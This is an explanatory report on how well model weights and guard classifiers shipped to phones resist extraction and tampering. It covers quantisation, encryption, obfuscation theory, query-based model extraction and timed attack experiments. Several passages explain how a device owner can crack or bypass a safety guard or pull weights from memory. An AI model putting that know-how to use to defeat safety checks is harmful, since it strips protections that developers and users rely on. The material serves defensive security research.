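# How well model weights and safety checks on users' devices resist extraction and tampering

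## What is shipped to the device and who attacks it

On-device AI means running a machine-learning model on a user's own phone or computer instead of on a company's servers. Such a model consists mostly of numbers called weights (or parameters), which the developer sets during training. Software combines these weights with a photograph, a message or a spoken question to compute an answer. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists the usual reasons for running models on the device: private data stays on the phone, answers arrive sooner, and features keep working offline.

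*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones can run language models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters. The third generation of foundation models that Apple announced that year includes two for its own devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. Small models that users don't notice are far more numerous. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) counted 320 model files on a single test installation of iOS, for tasks such as filtering text messages and deciding when to finish charging the battery.

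The customer receives all of these files, along with any software that guards them. Game publishers and other software vendors have shipped products this way for decades, and AI developers now borrow many of their protections against copying and cheating.

### From the developer to the user

A company that builds a chat assistant with 3 billion parameters trains it on its own machines, where the device owner can't see the process. But companies often start from a public model and adjust it on private data (fine-tuning). In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can work out which public model was used, which would mean that much of the product isn't secret.

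The assistant is too big to ship as trained. At 16 bits per weight, 3 billion weights fill 6 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks them by storing each weight as a small integer, with one scale factor for a whole group:

weight ≈ scale × integer

With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 7, because 0.37 / 0.05 = 7.4 and the conversion software rounds to the nearest whole number. The phone later computes 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 and cannot recover the missing 0.02. At 4 bits per integer, the same assistant needs about 1.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scales.

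*The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) treats 2 to 6 bits per weight as the practical range on devices. In *How Weight Encoding Affects Language Model Placement and Performance* (2026), a model of 28 million parameters took up 55.9 megabytes at 16 bits, 30.1 at 8 bits, and 10.7 when most weights could take only three values. How much quality a model loses from this rounding depends heavily on how the developer does it. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that a model of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 67.6 across nine benchmarks at full precision. With the paper's own method, the average was 60.8 at 3 bits and 45.2 at 2 bits. With GPTQ, an older and widely used method, it was 16.1 at 3 bits. Apple (2025) described 2-bit quantisation-aware training for its on-device model, which imitates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it.

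Quantization does not hide the weights. The scale is stored with the integers, so anyone who can read the file can multiply them to get the rounded weights. Agyemang and colleagues found 8-bit and 16-bit weights just as readable as 32-bit ones. Someone who copies the file gets the rounded value, 0.35, but not the original 0.37, which stayed with the company.

The developer next packs the quantised file into an app or an operating system. A device owner can unpack an app and search it for model files, which mostly follow a few standard formats. Taking the model from these files without running the program is called static extraction. Many app developers leave the file unprotected, though surveys differ on the share. In Apple's own systems, Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 of 1,137 model artefacts, and no encryption that their analyser could recognise. The figure of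 368 needs some care because it counts copies of one model on several platforms separately. Also, 43 of the 281 raw weight files behind it passed the readability test on samples in which every value was the same, which is weak evidence that their parameters are readable.

Reading such a file is easier than changing it. Apple's devices verify a seal over the system files at startup. On an unmodified device, even someone with full administrator rights can read the models among those files but cannot overwrite them. Agyemang and colleagues saw no further check when the system loaded a model, so once they had removed Apple's restrictions on a virtual test device, altered weights ran like any others.

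Some developers encrypt the model file. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains how to do this while building the app, which then loads the model like any other. An answer in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, says the device fetches the key and stores it locally when the app loads the model. According to *Encrypting Core ML models*, from a Packt programming handbook, the app then decrypts the model and loads the readable version into memory. Samsung's scheme has more safeguards. Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a system service that compares the calling app's name, developer key and version with a policy file, and a small program in protected hardware that derives the decryption key. The service then decrypts the model and passes it to the chips that will run it.

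Those chips may be the main processor, the graphics chip or a neural processor (one built for this kind of arithmetic), and in ordinary use all of them need the unencrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a chat assistant on a phone. Encrypting the stored file, known as encryption at rest, therefore doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of model extraction (not the *SoK* by Huang and colleagues), describe attackers who rely on the fact that a plaintext copy has to appear in memory before the app can use the model, however many layers of encryption the developer adds. Copying the decrypted model from memory is called dynamic extraction. With Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, one copy of memory would capture only a fraction of the weights, because the whole model sits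 in flash storage and the device loads only the parts that a given prompt needs.

Nayan and colleagues illustrate the remaining attacks and defenses with an attacker, Alice, and a developer, Bob, whose app diagnoses skin cancer. Alice first tries the easiest attack, unpacking the app to get the model, but Bob has encrypted it to prevent this. She then runs the app to read the model from memory, but Bob has put it in protected hardware. When she intercepts the data passing between the protected hardware and the rest of the phone, he scrambles it. Finally, she sends the model inputs and trains an imitation on its answers, so Bob makes the answers misleading.

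The assistant's answer must still pass a guard classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Apple lists language-specific guardrail models among its safety measures but does not specify in its announcement where they run. A guard typically produces a score, which ordinary code compares with a threshold before showing or blocking the answer. The device owner can attack the guard's weights, the threshold or the code. The threshold may be stored in a separate file. Agyemang and colleagues found a threshold of 0.85 for "promotional" messages in a settings file that ships alongside Apple's text-message filter.

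### The device owner as attacker

A device-owner attacker controls the machine that runs the protected software and can read and change its memory. Older literature on software protection calls this a "man-at-the-end" attacker. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 571 papers, lists the tools such an attacker can use on a machine of their choosing, from emulators to custom operating systems.

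A thief who targets the company's servers has to break in, and while he is inside, staff can notice him, cut the connection and change the passwords. A device owner already has the product. She can take the phone offline, try many attacks, restore it after each failure and continue into the next year, and the developer may never find out.

The attacker also sees more than a cloud service's customer, who has black-box access, limited to the inputs sent and the outputs received. White-box access means seeing the weights themselves. Zhou and colleagues note that on a device it can also include the code and the intermediate results of the computation. Nayan and colleagues classify partial or reconstructed models as grey-box information, between the two.

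Huang and colleagues consider attacks on model files practical because an attacker can work on her own installation. They consider it a much stronger assumption that an attacker can control what another user feeds into a model. However, *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that what an attacker learns from opening one model can help her craft misleading inputs for devices she cannot open.

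### Copying, altering, ignoring

"The model was hacked" can describe three outcomes that need different access and call for different defences.

The first is copying the weights. Extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model, exact or approximate. An approximate copy is a surrogate model, and Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful when

accuracy of surrogate ≥ accuracy of original − δ,

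where δ is the loss the attacker will tolerate. An attacker who wants a free assistant may not care whether every weight matches.

To alter the weights, an attacker needs write access as well as read access. On their unlocked test device, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 of the 208 bytes in the weight file of a model that predicts how to present suggestions, and its output flipped on seven of eight test inputs. They did not observe any system feature acting on the false output. Finding the few weights that matter is much harder in a model with billions of them, and Huang and colleagues list this difficulty as the main obstacle to this kind of attack.

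The last outcome is making the app ignore a check, which may not require changing any weights. Suppose the guard classifier labels an answer "not allowed". A crack removes the protection from the program, here by deleting the instruction that blocks the answer. A bypass leaves the protection in place but feeds it a false result, so the app receives "allowed" whatever the guard computes. Neither attack requires understanding the guard's weights, so an attacker could still defeat the check even if the developer hid them perfectly.

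### The protections

**Obfuscation** rewrites a program or a set of weights so that it works as before but is harder to understand. *Flexible Software Protection* (2020) describes how program obfuscation often replaces the order in which instructions run with an artificially complicated one. For example, the single line "if the score exceeds 0.85, block" becomes a long series of jumps with the same result. A simple version for weights shuffles the columns of a matrix before handing it to the graphics chip and unshuffles the results afterwards. Both methods are limited because legitimate use must still produce the right output, and an attacker can watch legitimate use.

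**Anti-debugging** is code that detects or disrupts the tools used to watch a program as it runs. A debugger lets its user pause a program, inspect its memory and change values. An app might check for signs of a debugger at start-up and quit if it finds any, but attackers have ready-made add-ons that defeat such simple checks, according to *Resilient Self-Debugging Software Protection* (2020). That paper describes a stronger variant in which the program acts as its own debugger. Operating systems generally allow one debugger per program, so the attacker must first detach the existing one and rebuild the functions it was performing.

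**Tamper detection** checks, while a program runs, whether its code or data have changed. MMGuard, a research tool that Huang and colleagues describe, computes a hash of the model (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) when the app starts, and stops before running the model if the hash is wrong. Because this check runs on the attacker's machine, the attacker can target it too.

A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a part of the processor whose memory is supposed to be unreadable to the rest of the device, including the operating system. Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX are common examples. A phone might store a payment key in a TEE so that the operating system can request signatures without being able to read the key. Language models are hard to run in a TEE because the protected memory is small and computation is slow, so designers tend to run only part of the computation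 there.

**Attestation** is a signed statement from hardware to a server about what software a device is running. In Offline Model Guard, another system in Huang and colleagues' survey, the developer uses attestation to verify the protected environment before sending it the encrypted model, which is decrypted only inside that environment. A server can withhold a model from a device that fails attestation, but a later failure does not remove a model that is already on the phone and works offline.

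### What it means for a protection to hold

De Sutter and colleagues state that current practical protections cannot prevent attacks altogether, and that someone with white-box access will succeed given enough time and resources. The defender aims to make the attack a bad investment. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) divides the attacker's investment into two parts: finding an attack in the lab and scaling it up outside.

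Describing a protection only as "broken" omits how long the attack took, how widely it works and whether an update can fix it. For example, one guard classifier might be defeated in an afternoon with a patch that anybody can download. Another might take a specialist two months to defeat on one phone model, only for the next update to undo the work. Both are broken, but the second may have done its job for nearly every user. A protection's time to break is the interval from its release to the first working copy, removal or bypass. Renewal means replacing a broken protection, key or check after release. It can restore a check, but it does little for weights that someone has already posted online, because a new key protects only the next model.

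Good measurements of this are scarce. De Sutter and colleagues found no accepted way to rate a protection's strength, and only 7 of the 571 papers they surveyed both proposed a new technique and tested how an opponent might adapt to it. An assessment therefore has to cover how long a protection delays an attacker who owns the device, what resources it requires from each side, and what the attacker gains, including whether that gain applies to one device or all of them.

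## What theory says about hiding a program or a model

A developer would prefer protection that doesn't depend on the attacker giving up. The ideal would be an obfuscator (a tool that rewrites programs) whose output reveals nothing to the person running it beyond the answers it gives to her inputs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

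### A program that no obfuscator can hide

Barak and colleagues called the sealed-box standard virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O meets it if three conditions hold for every program P:

- O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P. Roughly, if P doubles in size, the cost goes up by no more than a fixed factor.
- Anything an attacker can efficiently learn from the code of O(P), she could also have learned by running P and looking at the answers.

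The exact form of the last condition compares an attacker A, who holds the code, with a simulator S, who can only send inputs to P and read the outputs. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks faster than any inverse power of the program's length. An output of 1 means "yes" to some question about the program, such as whether it contains a particular key.

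The proof consists of a program that violates this condition under any obfuscator. It contains two random secrets, α and β, each of them (say) 128 bits long, and it has two modes:

- In lookup mode, it returns β if the input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- In test mode, it expects another program as its input. It runs that program on α and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who holds the code can feed it to itself. She makes a copy, fixes the copy in lookup mode and gives it to test mode, which returns 1. A decoy program is identical except that its lookup mode always returns 0. The same experiment on the decoy returns 0, so she can tell from one run which program she has. She doesn't need to understand the code, and scrambling it doesn't help, because the scrambled version must still behave like the original. Someone with only query access can tell the two programs apart only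 by guessing a secret. After 10^15 guesses, the chance of success is about 3 in 10^24.

The result extends in two ways that matter for models, both shown in the same paper. It still holds if the obfuscated program only approximates the original. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, it also holds for shallow circuits of threshold gates, which are closely related to simple neural networks. A sealed-box obfuscator that works for all neural networks therefore seems impossible too.

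Some programs can still be hidden despite the theorem. The usual example is a password check, which can store a one-way hash of the password instead of the password itself. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) points out that Barak and colleagues designed their functions to reveal internal state through inputs and outputs, which practical programs are unlikely to do. It concludes that there is plenty of room for techniques that work on a useful subset of programs. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to defeat the protection on a particular product, such as a guard classifier.

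### Indistinguishability obfuscation and its price

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, an iO scheme must obfuscate them so that no efficient attacker can tell which one an obfuscated circuit came from. For example, one circuit might compute 2x and the other x + x.

iO doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program with the same behaviour gives the secret away, the obfuscated one will too, which is why the self-testing program above does not rule out iO. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* cites a proof that an efficient iO scheme is the "best possible" obfuscation, meaning that its output leaks no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer of a neural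 network doesn't change its answers, so iO would conceal the original order. Whether iO would conceal the weights in any useful sense depends on whether some equivalent program of similar size does.

For years nobody knew whether iO could exist on solid foundations. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, every earlier construction relied on new hardness assumptions that its designers had made up for the purpose, and cryptanalysts had broken several of them. Their own construction, which they presented at a conference in 2021, relies on four assumptions with a longer history:

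- **Learning with errors (LWE)**: nobody can efficiently distinguish linear equations with a little noise in each from random numbers.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN)**: the same is true if only a few equations contain errors, but those errors are large.
- **SXDH**: a problem related to discrete logarithms stays hard in certain pairs of mathematical groups.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator**: there is a function that stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

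Earlier work had reduced iO to three of these (all but LPN) plus one missing component, a generator with a partly public seed. Computing the generator's output must take only degree-2 arithmetic on the private part of the seed. Jain and colleagues built this generator from LPN. They publish the seed masked with noisy equations, and because the errors are rare, a short private correction undoes their effect.

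This shows that iO can exist if the assumptions are true, but it doesn't make iO practical, because "polynomial" overhead can still be enormous. The slides of *Bad directions in cryptographic hash functions* (2015) cite an early implementation that took about 7 hours to obfuscate a program and 3 hours to evaluate it, and produced 31 gigabytes of output. They also describe the breaking of a 25-gigabyte challenge program that only had to recognise one secret input out of 16,384.

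Newer schemes have reduced the size of the output. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) summarises several, including one whose output is twice the size of the original circuit plus a term that depends on the circuit's depth, its input length and the security level. In another, the size grows only with the secret part of the program. That would help with a program that is mostly public, but nearly all of a privately trained model is secret.

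Running time is a much bigger obstacle. Many iO schemes start from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. To turn this into iO, older methods run the encryption algorithm again inside the encrypted computation for every bit of input. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced these nested encryptions with matrix multiplications, which they estimated made this step at least 2^118 times faster. Their abstract, as revised in June 2026, still describes iO as "far from practical" because the rest of the computation remains. They estimate that the improved step takes less than 10^-31 percent of the total evaluation time, so even if it took a billionth of a second, one evaluation would last more than 30 million billion years.

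The working code does less than the theory describes. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), Suegami said that the Diamond iO code hides an embedded key instead of a whole circuit, and that its parameters may be too optimistic for security. *Machina iO*, PSE's roadmap for the project, sets a 2026 goal of at least 64-bit obfuscation. If that refers to input size, 64 bits would hold eight letters of text, a very short prompt for a model on a phone.

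For now, a developer can't ship a model protected by iO, but none of this proves that iO has to be slow. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Lu, Mazor and colleagues, shows that under a standard assumption in complexity theory, an efficient scheme must add on the order of s / log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a circuit of a trillion gates, that is about 2.5 percent of the original (up to an unknown constant), so the bound leaves room for schemes with far less overhead than today's. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), the cryptographer Chris Peikert noted that computing on encrypted data had improved by many orders of magnitude in its first decade, and he expected something similar for obfuscation.

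### Potency, resilience and cost

Without a usable proof of security, engineers have to rate practical obfuscators some other way. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed measures that researchers still use:

- **Potency** is how much a transformation confuses a human reader.
- **Resilience** is how well it withstands automatic tools that try to undo it.
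- **Cost** is how much overhead it adds to the program.

Potency compares the complexity E of a program before and after the transformation:

potency = E(after) / E(before) − 1.

Suppose E counts branches, and an obfuscator turns the one-branch check "if the score exceeds 0.85, block" into code with 20 branches. The transformation's potency is 20/1 − 1 = 19. The new code is much harder for an attacker to understand, but one who only wants the app to receive "allowed" can overwrite the final result with one change in either version.

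None of the three measures gives the time needed to break an obfuscated program. Resilience comes closest, since it is based on the effort of writing a deobfuscation tool and the resources needed to run it, but the result is a grade. Converting that grade into days would require knowing who the attacker is, what tools they already have, and whether they need to understand the code at all.

Researchers don't agree on how to apply the measures either. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) discusses four approaches to defining potency, resilience and stealth (how hard it is to spot the protected code) and criticises each one. Two vendors could therefore both advertise "high resilience" even if their products aren't comparable.

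### What an attacker can learn from queries alone

If a perfect sealed-box obfuscator existed for a particular chat assistant, the developer could use it to seal the assistant and its guard classifier into a single program. The device owner then couldn't read or fine-tune the weights. She couldn't cut out the guard either, because a blocked answer would never leave the program. But she could still copy the entire program, run it on another machine, and send it as many inputs as she liked, with no server to count them.

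An attacker can recover the weights of some networks from queries alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made up of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

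A network with one neuron shows how the kinks give the weights away:

f(x, y) = 3 × max(0, 2x − y + 1)

The output is flat where the neuron is off, and where it is on, the output rises by 6 for each unit of x and falls by 3 for each unit of y. These slopes have the ratio 2 : −1, the same as the two weights. With y = 0, the kink lies at x = −0.5, so the constant is +1. The attacker can't tell whether the factor 3 belongs before or after the neuron, but both versions give identical answers. In a larger network, she looks for kinks along many lines, works out the first layer neuron by neuron, and then uses that layer to work out the next.

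With this approach, Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of 100,000 parameters in under an hour. They used about 3 million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The attack scaled badly to networks with many neurons because a kink doesn't show on which side its neuron is active (the neuron's sign). In deeper layers, the attack had to search through combinations of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found a polynomial-time way to recover the signs and demonstrated it on a network of about 1.2 million parameters.

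Both attacks need the exact numerical scores, but many apps reveal only a label, such as "dog" or "not allowed". An attacker who sees only labels can still search for inputs where the label changes. At these points, two scores are equal or one score equals the threshold. The points form a boundary of flat pieces that bends where a neuron switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack that, in theory, recovers a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. On a network with 100,000 parameters, the attack took several hours on a single processor core.

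Researchers disagree about whether label-only extraction stays feasible for deep networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented an attack that runs in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objects that some neurons are on for almost every input, so the attacker hardly ever sees them switch. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it leaves a non-negligible error. Waiting for it to switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. If that objection is right, depth gives some protection against label-only attacks, but the protection depends on how particular neurons happen to behave, which a developer can hardly guarantee.

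Researchers are also working on the other restrictions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the network's layout, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

These attacks are still far from working on a chat assistant. A model with 3 billion parameters is 2,500 times as large as the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked and 30,000 times as large as the one in the label-only experiment. Its inputs are words, which an attacker can't vary by tiny amounts to find a kink. Rounding also limits attacks that use scores. If an app rounds its scores to hundredths, a step of 0.0001 along a slope of 6 changes the score by 0.0006, which disappears in the rounding.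 If a quantised model also rounds its intermediate results, its scores change in small jumps instead of along straight lines.

A small guard classifier is a more realistic target, especially one that takes images or other continuous inputs. If each query took 10 milliseconds, 3 million queries would take a little over eight hours on the owner's phone. An attacker who will settle for a surrogate model doesn't need exact recovery, and laboratory studies have measured how good such copies get with black-box access.

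If an attacker can efficiently recover a network exactly from its answers, so can the simulator S in the sealed-box standard. The developer could then publish the weights in plain form and still meet the standard, because the weights would reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't learn from queries. Perfect obfuscation is therefore possible for such a network, but it doesn't keep the weights secret.

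### What renewal can and cannot repair

Theory doesn't predict how long a protection will take to break, but simple arithmetic shows what a given break time would mean for one that the developer keeps replacing. The model below uses assumed inputs for illustration, and its results don't come from a published source. Readers can replace the assumed break times with measured ones from controlled experiments and from the record of the game protection Denuvo.

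Suppose that breaks arrive at random, after m days on average, and that the developer renews the protection every R days. The chance that a version is still unbroken after t days is e^(−t/m). Adding this up over the version's life and dividing by R gives the share of its life for which it is unbroken:

share unbroken = (m / R) × (1 − e^(−R/m))

With a mean of 30 days and renewal every 90, this is (30/90) × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 32 percent. If someone finds a bypass that cuts the mean to 1 day, the share falls to about 1 percent. Renewing more often helps, but much less once breaks are fast:

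| Mean time to break | Renewal every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 32% | 63% | 89% |
| 1 day | 1% | 3% | 14% |

These shares matter for a safety check or copy protection, because a guard that works 32 percent of the time still blocks some misuse. A new version released on day 91 also makes attackers start again.

Renewal cannot recall extracted weights, and the leak also exposes any later version that contains the same weights. With the same 30-day mean time to break, the probability that someone extracts a version's weights within its 90 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. Reducing that probability to 5 percent would require a mean time to break of about 1,755 days, or nearly five years.

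Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful, and they err in different directions. It treats a break as equally likely on every day, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks learning how a protection works and then break it quickly. It also treats each version as a new problem, but attackers reuse tools and knowledge, so the second version may last a few days where the first lasted months. A bypass that attacks the operating system underneath the check might work on every future version, so releasing a new one would not help. On the other hand, attackers may ignore a version that nobody wants, and a leaked model loses value when the developer releases a much better one.

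The model also assumes that a break reaches every user at once, so a specialist's attack on a single phone counts the same as a downloadable patch. For renewal, the formula assumes that every device installs the new version on the day it comes out, but the owner of an offline phone can decline the update and keep using the version she has already broken.

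## Controlled experiments with people, contests and AI agents

The renewal formula needs a measurement of how long a protection takes to break, and the most direct way to get one is to time people as they attack a protected program. Researchers have seldom done this. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) knew of no public study that had measured how much obfuscation delays a human attacker when they reported their work with students in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*. The closest earlier study asked ten students to reverse engineer compiled programs (work out how they operate from the finished program), but it did not compare obfuscated and plain versions.

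At a 2019 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, specialists discussed their suspicion that the whole field tested its protections badly. De Sutter and colleagues say they began their survey because this suspicion rested on gut feeling and anecdotes. They say testing is difficult partly because attackers can reach the same goal in many ways. An experiment that times one route, such as reading the code, doesn't show how long the protection would last against another.

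### Students cheating in small programs

Ceccato and colleagues ran five experiments with 74 students from four universities. The students attacked two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client, each with a little over 1,000 lines of code. They worked from code that a decompiler had reconstructed from the finished programs, as a real attacker would. Each student attended two sessions of two hours and attacked a different program and a different version of the code in each.

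In the racing game, the students first answered two questions about the code, such as which lines count the laps. Then they had to cheat by letting the car cut through the middle of the track and stopping the fuel from running down. The researchers ran test cases to check that the changes worked.

The experiments tested two obfuscations. Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names with random ones, so a variable called "fuel" might become "x7q". Opaque predicates add branches whose conditions always have the same result, which a reader can't easily deduce. One side of each branch holds the real code, and the other holds faulty code that never runs. The extra branches roughly tripled the length of both programs.

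| Students | Versions compared | Successful changes | Mean minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 PhD | plain / renamed | 33 of 38 / 24 of 40 | 4.5 / 9.9 |
| 10 master's | plain / renamed | 15 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 11.4 / 14.8 |
| 16 master's | plain / opaque predicates | 21 of 32 / 22 of 28 | 5.6 / 8.6 |
| 13 master's | renamed / opaque predicates | 6 of 8 / 9 of 12 | 11.5 / 11.3 |
| 13 bachelor's | renamed / opaque predicates | 0 of 17 / 2 of 21 | too few to compare |

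Among the PhD students, renaming reduced the odds of a successful change from 6.6:1 (33 successes and 5 failures) to 1.5:1, and successful changes took about twice as long. Opaque predicates made changes about 50 percent slower but had no significant effect on how many succeeded. In the two experiments that compared the obfuscations directly, success rates didn't differ significantly, but the bachelor's students took almost twice as long to answer questions correctly about renamed code (an average of 33 minutes, compared with 18).

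This result surprised the researchers, because renaming is the simpler technique. A potency score based on counting branches would give it zero. But the students could cheat without understanding the whole program. They only had to find the few lines that reduce the fuel, and a variable called "fuel" makes those lines easy to find. In a questionnaire, some students said that renaming made these lines hard to find, though few of them had trouble changing the lines afterwards. Opaque predicates left the names in place, and an attacker who runs the program can see which side of a branch is never used. Leftover names could similarly help an attacker find the line that acts on a guard classifier's output.

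The bachelor's students succeeded in only 2 of 38 attempts to change obfuscated code, while the PhD students succeeded in 24 of 40. An average delay therefore means little unless we know who the attacker is. The fastest attacker matters most when one published crack defeats a protection everywhere, so Ceccato and colleagues also reported the shortest times. For the PhD students, renaming raised the shortest time for the shortcut from 1 minute to 10. The shortest recorded time for the fuel cheat was 1 minute on plain code and 0 minutes on renamed code.

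One result seems to support renewal. Students answered questions about plain code more efficiently in their second session, but practice helped them very little on obfuscated code. However, they practiced for only a few hours, and the second session used a different program. An attacker facing a renewed product already knows most of its code.

These times are short because the tasks were small. The researchers told the students which feature to change, and the programs had no anti-debugging or tamper detection to get past. Ceccato and colleagues concede that students may lack hackers' expertise, but argue that many hackers are not that different from the best students, which their experiments couldn't test. The finding that names matter more than extra branches seems more likely to carry over to a commercial app than the measured times.

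### How experienced attackers work

For *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017), researchers asked professional hackers for written reports on their attacks, covering what they did, assumed and decided, and what return they got for the effort. The researchers read each report sentence by sentence and gave a short label to every passage about how the hackers came to understand the code. The hackers chose how much detail to include, and some skipped points. Reports like these are better evidence of how attackers work than of how long a protection lasts.

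*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) draws on several observational studies of human analysts to describe the steps they typically follow. The analyst first identifies the file type, the processor it runs on and any protections. She then turns the machine code into a readable form and looks for the branches that decide the outcome. Next she tries to recognise the main algorithm and work out which conditions a valid input must meet. Finally she builds and tests a tool or an altered copy of the program that gives the result she wants.

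People usually repeat these steps. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of people reverse engineering two small programs. On one program, about 86 percent of the functions a typical top performer opened were ones they had already looked at. They also renamed functions and added notes as they learned what each part did. An analyst facing renamed code can gradually rebuild the missing names this way, which takes time but no special technique.

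Measurements on commercial protections are harder to find, and not all of them are reliable. *ShieldedCode* (2026), which proposes its own protection, includes a test in which 12 graduate students and 3 professional reverse engineers worked on 20 functions protected by virtualisation. This technique translates code into instructions for an invented processor and ships an interpreter for them with the program. The paper reports an average of 3.4 hours and a 67 percent success rate for the commercial product VMProtect, and 3.9 hours and 58 percent for its competitor Themida. But it also says that participants had a fixed budget of 30 to 45 minutes per function. These statements contradict each other unless the hours are totals over several functions or sessions, so the figures are a poor basis for estimating how long either product takes to break.

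### The WhibOx contests

An app that decrypts its model without protected hardware has to carry the key in its own code. White-box cryptography tries to hide the key by merging it with the steps of the cipher, so it never appears in memory as a separate value. Companies use it for copy protection and mobile payments. According to WhibOx, the organiser of a series of public contests, some companies build their own schemes and rely on keeping the technique secret because scientifically sound schemes are hard to design.

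In the contests, designers post a program with a hidden key and anyone can try to extract it. In the first, which ran from May to September 2017, designers submitted C source code for AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. The source code could be at most 50 megabytes, the compiled program at most 20 megabytes, and the average running time at most one second (Treff, 2019, *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*). These limits are generous for a cipher, which normally takes a few kilobytes and runs in microseconds.

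Designers submitted 94 programs, one of them invalid. Attackers broke all the others, and only 13 survived the roughly one day needed to earn points. The strongest lasted 28 days. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) credits it to Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, with 406 points. The next five designers scored 78, 66, 55, 36 and 28. All six scores fit a rule that gives a program one point for its first day, two for its second and so on. If that was the rule, the runners-up lasted about 12, 11, 10, 8 and 7 days.

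The renewal formula assumes that breaks arrive at a constant rate, which doesn't fit these results. If 13 of 93 valid programs survive the first day, a constant rate implies a mean time to break of about 12 hours. A developer who renewed such a protection every week would have it intact for about 7 percent of the time. But at that rate, the chance that even one of the 93 programs would last a week is about 1 in 10,000, whereas six designers seem to have produced programs that did. The contest evidently mixed many weak designs with a few strong ones. A mean break time for white-box cryptography would therefore overstate how long most of these products last and badly understate how long the best ones do.

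Attacks that require little reading of the code may have broken many of the weak designs. Treff's assessment separates such automated attacks from those that need manual work. One method, differential computation analysis, records the values a program handles while it encrypts many inputs. The attacker guesses a small part of the key and checks statistically whether the guess predicts the recorded values. Another, differential fault analysis, disturbs a calculation and compares the faulty output with the correct one. Making the code harder to read does little against either method, because the attacker only needs to run it.

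The second contest, from March to August 2019, also used AES, and some programs survived every attack. Biryukov and Udovenko won again, with 3,308 points, more than four times the runner-up's 728 (WhibOx, 2019). The unbroken programs had lasted at most the 156 days of the contest, and less if their designers submitted them after it began, so nobody can tell from this result how much longer they would have survived.

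It is hard to say what the strongest programs had in common beyond their authors, because for 2017 Treff found a detailed public write-up only for the winning design, and participants could stay anonymous and keep their methods secret. The same team won twice, which suggests that the designers' skill matters a great deal. A company that buys white-box protection can't assume that it matches the winning entry.

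In 2021, the organisers switched to ECDSA, a signature scheme that programs use to prove their identity, among other things. Its signatures contain a value

s = (h + r × d) / k,

calculated with remainders modulo a large number. Here h is a fingerprint of the message, d is the secret key, k is a second secret that should never repeat, and r is a public value derived from k. Two signatures with the same k give two equations in two unknowns, from which anyone can calculate d. The program must therefore protect two secrets on a machine where the attacker can interfere with every step.

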